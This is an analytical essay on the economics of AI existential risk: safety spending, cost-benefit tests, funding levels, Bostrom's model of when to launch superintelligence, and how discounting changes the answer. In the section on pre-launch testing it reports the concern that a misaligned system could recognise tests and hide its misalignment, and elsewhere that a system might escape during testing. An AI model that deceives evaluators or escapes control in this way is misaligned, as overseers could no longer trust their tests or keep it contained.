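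Growiec and Prettner's more useful contribution concerns risks that arrive late. An AI might begin with good goals and later acquire bad ones that nobody can correct. They ask how likely this could be before launching the AI stopped being worthwhile. If extinction would come fifty years after the AI took over, the highest acceptable probability is about 1.2%, more than four times the limit for immediate extinction. The limit is higher because people would have fifty rich years first, and at a 3% discount rate the years after that count for only about a fifth as much.

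They find that certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With Jones's value of life, about 63 years would be enough. It is hard to believe that humanity should agree to die out within a lifetime in exchange for faster growth, which is a reason to doubt the discount rate, or the practice of valuing humanity's future the way a consumer values next year's income.

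Growiec and Prettner conclude that, in their preferred case, society should never launch if the danger instead keeps growing with the economy. Here, too, they assume the link between growth and danger without any measurements of it.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Companies may build dangerous AI whether or not society would choose to take the risk. It then makes sense to ask how much to spend on making it less dangerous, as Jones (2025) does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

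In this model, people spend a share s of their income on reducing the risk and consume the rest. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes a 1% risk and a low effectiveness of 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut the risk only to 0.9999%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. This estimate counts only people alive now.

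In the full version of his model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. He then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1% would be enough to make the best share zero, and so would making spending only a fifth as effective.

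The 15.8% figure is too high on Jones's own assumptions. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so spending that share of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. This spending would reduce the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years as a single period with an income of 1 but expresses the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates that value tenfold relative to the spending. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The 1.8% in the simpler calculation makes sense for one year of spending against a risk at the end of that year. Spread over ten years, it becomes about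 0.18% a year.

A 15.8% share would be right for someone who puts the ten-year risk at 10%. That estimate is not unusual, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions did not use his ten-year limit. So his conclusion could still hold for people more worried than his baseline assumes. The abstract of the published chapter (2025) keeps the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios.

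Growiec and Prettner arrive at even larger amounts. With γ = 1 and 30% growth, they calculate that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption would drop to an eighth of today's level, and most people would find the first year unbearable, but at 30% growth it would recover after seven years. A seven-year setback on the way to enormous wealth is a reasonable sacrifice to avoid a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

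### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some safety research could be worth funding even if the optimal spending in Jones's baseline were zero. In that baseline, the first billion dollars removes only about 0.0025% of the risk that spending can remove. If the first research projects remove much more risk per dollar than that, some spending is worthwhile even when the risk is low. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so a billion dollars is well spent if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 3.3 million.

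Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this kind of test to a list of actual policies, including better vaccines, monitoring for new diseases, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and then calculate the benefit in steps:

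- With nearly nine billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

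The benefits exceed the costs even though every choice in the calculation is cautious, except perhaps the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so people can support the spending without caring about future generations.

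This method also avoids a problem with very large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, so the value of a statistical life becomes less reliable as the risk grows. A reduction of 0.055 percentage points is only five or six times as large as the risks economists usually study. At $7 million a life, that reduction is worth $3,850 to each American, which many people could afford over ten years.

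The weakness is that most of the money would not go to AI. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and much of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. They do not estimate separately how much the AI work would help. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. People who think there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe, and that research can reduce it at all, will probably accept that the spending would do this much, but people who think alignment research is useless or mostly speeds up dangerous systems will not. Nielsen fears that some alignment research does speed them up.

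Cost-benefit analysis can also justify stopping further spending on safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that each extra dollar buys less safety, partly because good policies overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the chance that it starts to spread, and better detection halves the chance that it then destroys civilization. Either policy alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only another 0.25. They conclude that a government that funded everything ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that put enormous weight on future generations. If they are right, people who disagree about the value of the far future can still agree on most of the budget.

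### What people actually spend

In 2020, philanthropists and others spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to an estimate that Growiec and Prettner quote. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Many entries are estimates, and some grants appear twice because one funder passes money to another.

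At the 2026 rate of $1.8 billion a year, private donors would spend the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI in less than six years. But that rate is still far below the amounts in Jones's model. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion, more than 150 times as much. Private investors put a similar amount, $285.9 billion, into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That was about $500 for every dollar of safety grants that year.

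Grant totals exclude what governments and AI companies spend on safety. The companies may spend a lot, since their researchers and computers are expensive, but few people do the work. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Total spending is also hard to define, because some alignment work improves the product too.

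Much more money might not buy much more safety right away. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that they closed a call for proposals because they had too few people to run it alongside their other work. An organization that struggles to give away $1 billion well could not quickly give away $280 billion. This is a reason to train researchers and grantmakers early, since a sudden increase in spending just before a dangerous launch would mostly be wasted.

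Companies could act faster by moving computing power they already have. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a company that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the simulation, this cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Also taking computing power from research on stronger models lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

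These effects are far larger than the third of a percentage point that Jones's society buys with 15.8% of its GDP. The gap comes from the curves that Gan and Jones each chose to relate spending to risk, not from evidence about safety research. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its testers before and after a new training method, but they cannot yet convert that into a change in the probability of extinction.

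## Life expectancy and the best time to deploy superintelligence

Waiting is another way to improve safety, but people who die of ordinary causes during the wait miss the benefits of superintelligence. In his paper on timing, Bostrom works out how long a wait is worth that loss, considering only people alive now.

Bostrom also applies his comparison with heart surgery to timing. A patient can postpone the operation in the hope of a safer method, but each day of waiting carries a small risk of death, and those risks add up. In this comparison, alignment research makes the operation safer.

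### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model leaves out postponement. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People who faced that risk every year would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

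(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The limit is this high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life also improved, so that every year after the launch was worth twice a year now, the limit would rise to two thirds.

Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed to a footnote that lets the risk be read as the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be exactly as good as a 97% chance of extinction, yet almost everyone would find that launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that calling 97% acceptable would risk being "highly misleading". The calculation covers only life expectancy and ignores how evenly people share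 the extra years and whether later years are worth less. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the totals matched.

### When waiting stops paying

To find the best launch date, suppose that safety research makes the risk of catastrophe at launch, P, fall at a continuous rate k, so that after t years it is P₀e^(−kt). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). A successful launch then gives each person who lives to see it 1/m₁ years on average. Waiting for one more short period, a fraction dt of a year, has three effects on each person's expected years:

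- they live through the period, which adds up to dt;
- the risk falls by kP × dt, which adds kP × dt/m₁;
- they may die before the launch, with probability m₀ × dt, which costs (1 − P) × m₀ × dt/m₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Dividing by dt, multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives the condition

P > (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀). Bostrom reaches the same answer in his Appendix A by finding the launch date that maximizes life expectancy. That date is t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)], the time the risk takes to fall from P₀ to that threshold. If safety never improves, k is zero and the threshold is 97%, the same limit as in the choice between launching now and never launching.

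Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, so that k is about 0.105. The threshold is 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to reach it. About a fifth of the people alive today will have died by then, but waiting still raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years, for an immediate launch, to about 910. If the risk halves every year instead, k is about 0.69, the threshold is 3.4%, and the wait is 3.9 years.

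The waits in this table come from Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50%, and the thresholds come from the rule above.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

An early launch is favored when safety progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, a year's delay takes half a percentage point off a 50% risk, while 2.5% of people die. Starting from a 50% risk, the longest optimal wait is just under ten years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8% a year. The result is uncomfortable because it means that people who had almost stopped making AI safer should respond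 by launching it despite a roughly 50% risk of killing everyone.

Long waits do occur in the model when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. At a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years. (The published table has 14.3, a misprint that a forum reader found by recalculating it.)

The death rate matters as much as the rate of safety progress. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. If the death rate is about 0.75% a year, the world's actual rate, instead of 2.5%, the risk threshold for deployment drops from 18.6% to 6%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait then grows from about nine years to about 20. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait is somewhere between those two figures.

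The same rule applies on an impersonal view if m₀ stands for the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization. If that chance were 0.1% and a successful launch removed it, the threshold would be about 0.9%, and a 50% risk would take 38 years to fall to that level. Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021) that weighs the two dangers this way.

### If later years are worth less

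The calculations so far give the 1,400th year of life the same value as the coming year. Bostrom doubts that people value their years this way, since few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus for playing. He therefore makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 1 − γ, and sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. A life twice as long is then worth about 1.67 times as much, and the largest risk of death worth taking to double one's remaining years falls from 50% to 40%.

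In this version Bostrom also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and he discounts the future by 3% a year. With those assumptions held fixed, and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising γ, the measure of risk aversion, from zero to 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, when the risk is down to 20.6%. His highest value of γ lengthens the wait only to nine years, and he concludes that even substantial aversion to risk does not change the overall picture much.

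That conclusion holds for the range he tries, but 0.26 is mild curvature. Someone who would accept at most a 7% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life has a γ of about 0.9. In the choice between launching now and never, with lifespans fixed at 1,400 and 40 years respectively, a γ of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%, while a γ of 0.9 lowers it to 30%. The health economists asked people about lives of ordinary length, so their estimates are a weak guide to how anyone would value the centuries after that.

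### Where a pause buys the most safety

Safety research may advance unevenly. Until developers can build superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress after developers build the system and before they deploy it, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

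He considers eight scenarios with different timetables. In one, the system already exists and safety progress goes through four phases. In the last column, he applies the rule for when waiting is worthwhile.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Waiting pays if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 2% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 32% |
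| Slow progress | Indefinite | 2% | 54% |

A 50% risk falls to 35% during the burst and to 26% by the end of the following year. Progress then slows to 5% a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%, so the best time to launch is after 1.3 years. Bostrom's full model, which includes discounting, curvature and a better life after the launch, also gives 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

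Bostrom also asks whether developers should hurry to reach the point where the burst begins. Suppose a capable system is five years away, and safety research lowers a 50% risk by 5% a year until then. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is again to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, then launch at a risk of about 20%. But if developers could build the system immediately, they should do so, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. This adds six percentage points of risk but avoids five years of ordinary deaths, which at 2.5% a year would total about 12% of people.

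This reasoning underlies Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly toward a capable system, because safety research progresses slowly until they have one, and then take their time before deploying it. In this example, they would wait only a little more than a year, then launch with a one-in-four risk of killing everyone.

The advice to hurry depends partly on a burst of safety progress once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom chose the figures of 70% and 25% a year to illustrate this idea, and has no data on how fast the research would go. He also assumes that all the danger from the new system comes at launch. A system dangerous enough to need a pause might escape or be stolen while researchers were still testing it. If so, finishing the system would carry its own risk, and there would be less reason to finish it early.

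Competition also limits the pause. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which developer leads, and that any lead is a few months. A developer acting alone might manage a 3.6-month pause but probably could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead. A longer pause would need an agreement with competitors or government action, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

With better medicine, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. If death rates fell to Bostrom's post-launch level before anyone launched, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Narrow AI tools of the kind Aguirre favors could be one way to lower death rates that far. In the forum discussion, a reader complained that Bostrom treats this scenario as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. This omission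 matters because an immediate launch is much harder to justify if today's 40-year-olds have a good chance of living to see a later one. Bostrom replied that longevity research had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

Another reader asked about freezing people's brains after death in the hope that a later superintelligence could revive them. If that worked, many deaths during the wait would not be permanent. Bostrom gave current methods "at least a somewhat decent chance" of preserving people well enough, but noted that almost nobody uses them.

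### Testing before the launch

These calculations assume that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops that assumption in his last model. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk at that moment.

Even one such test can change the estimated risk substantially. The average of the seven risks is 50% before the test. Leaving aside the safety progress between tests, a pass lowers the average to about 20% and a failure raises it to about 80%. With tests like these, people do better to choose a rule than a date, so that they launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In the four-phase scenario above, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1% risk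 and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99%. Someone who knew from the start that the risk was 1% would launch at once, so the 1.4-year wait is due to uncertainty about the risk.

Testing can make the average launch later or earlier. In the same scenario, Bostrom finds that it delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the moderate phase is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing increases expected utility by about 3% in both cases.

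The weak point of launching early after repeated passes is the assumption that a dangerous system would fail the tests. Häggström, in a comment on Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably know enough about its situation to hide its misalignment, and that research has found early signs of such awareness in current systems. A dangerous system that could recognize a test might pass every time by hiding its misalignment, and would then be released sooner than under a fixed delay. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

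### Who would want an early launch

The best launch date depends on how long a person expects to live. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who expects to live another five years has a yearly death rate of about 20%, and they gain from waiting only when the risk is above 65%. Since the risk starts below that, an immediate launch is best for them. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so they gain from waiting as long as the risk keeps falling, at least until age makes them more likely to die.

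People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom combines these differences with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Since many of the worst-off people are old, sick or poor, a prioritarian should favor an earlier launch than someone who weighs everyone's benefits equally would. The younger populations of poor countries don't reverse the argument, because he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

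Bostrom considers a "full cup" view of lifespan, which would favor a much later launch. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. Old people would then gain little from a launch, and young people would risk losing the normal lifespan they could otherwise expect. Bostrom suspects the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they valued more life even in poor health.

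The prioritarian argument depends on the assumption that the worst-off would share in the benefits. Poor and sick people have the most reason to accept the gamble only if they can expect to get the treatments. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours, and would not justify any noticeable risk. Bostrom sets aside the question of who receives the benefits, except where it depends on timing.

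### The dispute over the paper

Much of the criticism concerned what the calculation leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on the forum that ordinary people want more than years of life, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed. He thinks the person-affecting view should be represented in a "moral parliament" of competing views, and that working out each view separately is a sensible start. He expects concern for aging parents, which favors hurrying, to roughly balance concern for children, which favors waiting. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate study of existential risk, which he had planned but set aside.

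One reader reran Bostrom's basic model and found that the best launch date depends heavily on whether people care about future generations. The reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves would do best to wait eight months. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which would lower their remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 but cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it, so even a modest concern for the future can postpone the launch by a decade.

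Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the paper's moral view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend little on the distant future and leave their debts to later generations. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not caring whether there are any. The rerun of the model supports him, because a small amount of concern for future generations changed the answer.

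Kulveit also thought the surgery comparison left the patient out of the decision, as if a planner could schedule the operation by adding up years of life. Häggström wants a majority of humanity to consent first. He anticipates the objection that people misunderstand their own interests, and calls it paternalistic. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient can make the final choice and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He expects the actual decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and wants to know how people might nudge them. With this reply he defends the analysis but does not explain who would be entitled to act on it.

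Like Häggström, Kulveit feared that readers would take the paper as policy advice. He predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the harbor slogan without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom found that plausible, and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". Habryka complained that the paper often states its conclusions without a reminder that they hold only on one moral view. Bostrom pointed to the subtitle, which limits the paper to "Existing People", but Habryka answered that existing people care about the future too. One important claim is worded differently in the two versions of the paper. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon raises our life expectancy, but in the forum version he writes "becomes plausible".

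Häggström accuses Bostrom of accelerationism, or support for speeding up AI development. He sees the restriction to existing people as a way to deny responsibility for reckless conclusions, and faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He cites as reckless the finding that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the paper even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic model, this happens only when safety research makes no progress, so waiting could never help. Once Bostrom adds discounting, better lives and curvature, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

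The broader charge is harder to dismiss because most of Bostrom's results favor developers reaching a capable system sooner than they otherwise would when they can choose their pace, even when the starting risk is 50%. He told forum readers that the person-affecting view would favor a "much slower and more risk-averse pace" if people were safe from both early death and the collapse of civilization.

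## How discounting the future changes the answer

A discount rate normally reduces the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, and these reductions compound. At 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 5% of its value, and one 200 years away keeps about 0.25%. An endless series of equally good years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and 95% of that value comes from the first century.

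Discounting therefore shrinks the main benefit of superintelligence in Bostrom's model, which is a much longer life. If every year counts equally, a life that averages 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one that averages 40. At a 3% annual discount rate, the long life is worth 32.6 years and the ordinary one 18.2, so the long life is worth less than twice as much. In the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone falls from 97% to 44%.

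### What a discount rate is made of

Economists often calculate the discount rate for money with a rule named after Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician who published the theory behind it in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + γg

Here ρ is pure time preference, or impatience. The other term, γg, accounts for growing wealth. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, people in the future will be richer and an extra dollar will benefit them less, by an amount that depends on the curvature γ. At γ = 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich benefits about a third as much from an extra dollar. With 2% growth, that doubling takes 35 years, so the benefit of an extra dollar falls by 3% a year. Someone with a ρ of 1% would then discount money at 4% a year.

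The growth term discounts dollars and should not be applied to lives. Richer people pay more to stay alive. In Jones's model, this raises the dollar value of a year of life at least as fast as γg lowers the value of a dollar, so only ρ is left to reduce the value of a future year of life. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, γg would be 45%, and a dollar ten years away would be worth about a cent today, but a death ten years away would still be about as bad as a death now.

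A benefit may also never reach anyone, because the people it was meant for have died or civilization has collapsed. If that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected value of the benefit falls by 1% for each year of delay, just as it would if ρ were 1%. This kind of discounting doesn't require impatience. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate on grounds of risk and argues that it will usually be lower than the rates economists infer from behavior. Bostrom models deaths separately from impatience and warns against counting them again in the discount rate.

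The best-known dispute over these numbers is about climate policy. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance of human extinction. He used a γ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, used a ρ of 1.5%, a γ of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. Climate damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $247 today at Stern's rate and $4 at Nordhaus's. Stern wanted the world to immediately start spending about 1% of its GDP a year on cutting emissions. Nordhaus wanted a modest carbon tax that would rise over time.

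Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates came from ρ, although people often describe the dispute as one about whether future generations matter. Someone who shared Stern's ρ and accepted Nordhaus's other figures would have used a rate of 4.1%. Tarsney, in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?*, separates impatience from growing wealth and considers a discount rate a poor proxy for either. Drupp and colleagues (2015) surveyed 197 experts on discounting and asked each separately for ρ, γ and expected growth, as well as an overall rate.

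The rule has limits that matter for AI. Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard model behind it treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich. If AI made the average person ten times richer but left some people no richer, an extra dollar would still be worth as much to them as it is today. The model also takes the size of the population as given, so it can't be used to assess how bad it would be for the population to fall to zero.

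### Whether later welfare should count for less

Ramsey thought ρ should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree that ρ should be zero.

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued for the same view in a 1992 essay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today outweighs two million deaths in 500 years, and it is hard to see why the date alone would make a death so much less bad. Cowen and Parfit think time is usually a proxy for other factors, such as that later people may be richer and that predictions about them are less certain. Policymakers can account for those factors directly, and have no reason to expect them all to grow at the same fixed percentage a year. Distance in space also makes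 it harder to know what will help people, but nobody would discount their welfare by a percentage for every mile.

One defense of a positive ρ is that people clearly have one. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average. Economists who fit models to whole economies use about 5%. At 33%, a benefit ten years away would keep only about 5% of its value, the same share it would keep after a century at 3%. People are also less patient about health than about money, and more patient in nature than on city streets. A government trying to respect its citizens' preferences would struggle to find a single rate in this evidence.

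Most of these preferences also concern people's own rewards, so they don't show that anyone thinks a stranger's death in 2126 matters less than a stranger's death next year. They are therefore more relevant to Bostrom's question of what existing people should want for themselves. Someone who cares less about their own ninetieth year may regret it at ninety, but they are not treating anybody else as less important.

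Another defense of discounting appeals to special ties. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may put its children and grandchildren ahead of people born in 500 years. Mogensen suspects that philosophers settled on a discount rate of zero partly because they neglected such reasons, and he defends the appeal to special ties against two objections from Parfit. The first is that special ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle instead of giving the money to a stranger, but he may not poison the stranger to get her one. The second is that ties weaken over a few generations and then level off, since someone born in 1,000 years is hardly more of a stranger than someone born in 500. A constant rate of 3% would still give the later person less than a millionth of the earlier person's weight. Both objections seem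 strong in the case of AI, where the harm is extinction and the future might be very long.

Kenneth Arrow and other economists have objected that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If invested money returns 5% a year indefinitely, people who want to maximize total welfare should save a share of their income equal to (1 − ρ/5%)/γ. At γ = 1.5, lowering ρ from 3% to zero raises that share from 27% to 67%, for the benefit of descendants who will be richer anyway.

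Few people would accept that, but they can reject it without discounting anyone's welfare. Greaves distinguishes how good an outcome is from what people are obliged to do about it. On a common view, people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them even when they could do more good elsewhere. So ρ can be zero even if there is a limit on how much any generation has to sacrifice. Raising ρ is a clumsy way to set that limit, because it also makes distant deaths negligible even when people could prevent them with almost no sacrifice.

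### When impatience favors waiting

It is natural to expect impatient people to want superintelligence sooner, but some of them should want it later. To see why, take the ten-year example again, with a 20% risk of catastrophe now or 10% in ten years, and suppose that nobody dies of anything else. Let life be worth 1 a year before the launch and q a year after a successful one. Write D for e^(−10ρ), the weight of a benefit ten years away. If an endless ordinary life counts as 1 in total, then:

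- launching now is worth 0.8q;
- waiting is worth (1 − D) + 0.9qD, where 1 − D is the value of the ten ordinary years before the launch.

If q = 1, superintelligence improves nothing, and waiting is better than launching now at every discount rate. Waiting is worth at least 0.9, compared with 0.8 for launching now. A higher discount rate widens the gap, because the safe decade becomes a larger share of what people have to lose.

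If q = 10, launching now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 1 + 8D. Waiting is then better only if D is above 7/8, which requires ρ to be below about 1.3%. At ρ = 3%, waiting is worth only 6.9, because people mind spending ten more years at a tenth of the quality of life they could have had.

Bostrom finds the same reversal in his full model, where people also die while they wait. The table shows the best length of time to wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Most of the figures come from Bostrom, and the rest are calculated with his formula.

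| Discount rate ρ | Longer life only | Longer and twice as good | Longer and ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

For someone who doesn't discount the future, the quality of life after the launch hardly affects the best launch date. The extra centuries are already worth so much that the best date depends almost entirely on the chance of living to enjoy them. For someone with a 5% discount rate, the quality of life after the launch changes the best date by ten years.

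Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows where the effect changes direction. Discounting brings the launch forward only if

q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k,

where m₀ and m₁ are again the death rates before and after the launch and k is the rate of safety progress. With the death rates Bostrom assumes and a risk that falls by 10% a year, life has to become at least 23% better. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it has to become 3.4 times as good. His tables fit this. When the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, and life would become twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 22 to 31 years.

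A 23% improvement is tiny compared with what Amodei or Altman expects. People who share their hopes and expect safety research to go reasonably well should therefore treat impatience as a reason to hurry, while those who expect superintelligence mainly to extend lives much like today's should treat the same value of ρ as a reason for delay.

Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching AI no matter how high the risk. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34%. Without discounting, that threshold is 19%.

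For people alive today, some of the longest waits in Bostrom's tables are effectively decisions not to launch. When superintelligence only lengthens life and a 50% risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once. At a 3% discount rate, the best choice is to wait 142 years. In the model, fewer than 3% of the people alive today would still be living by then.

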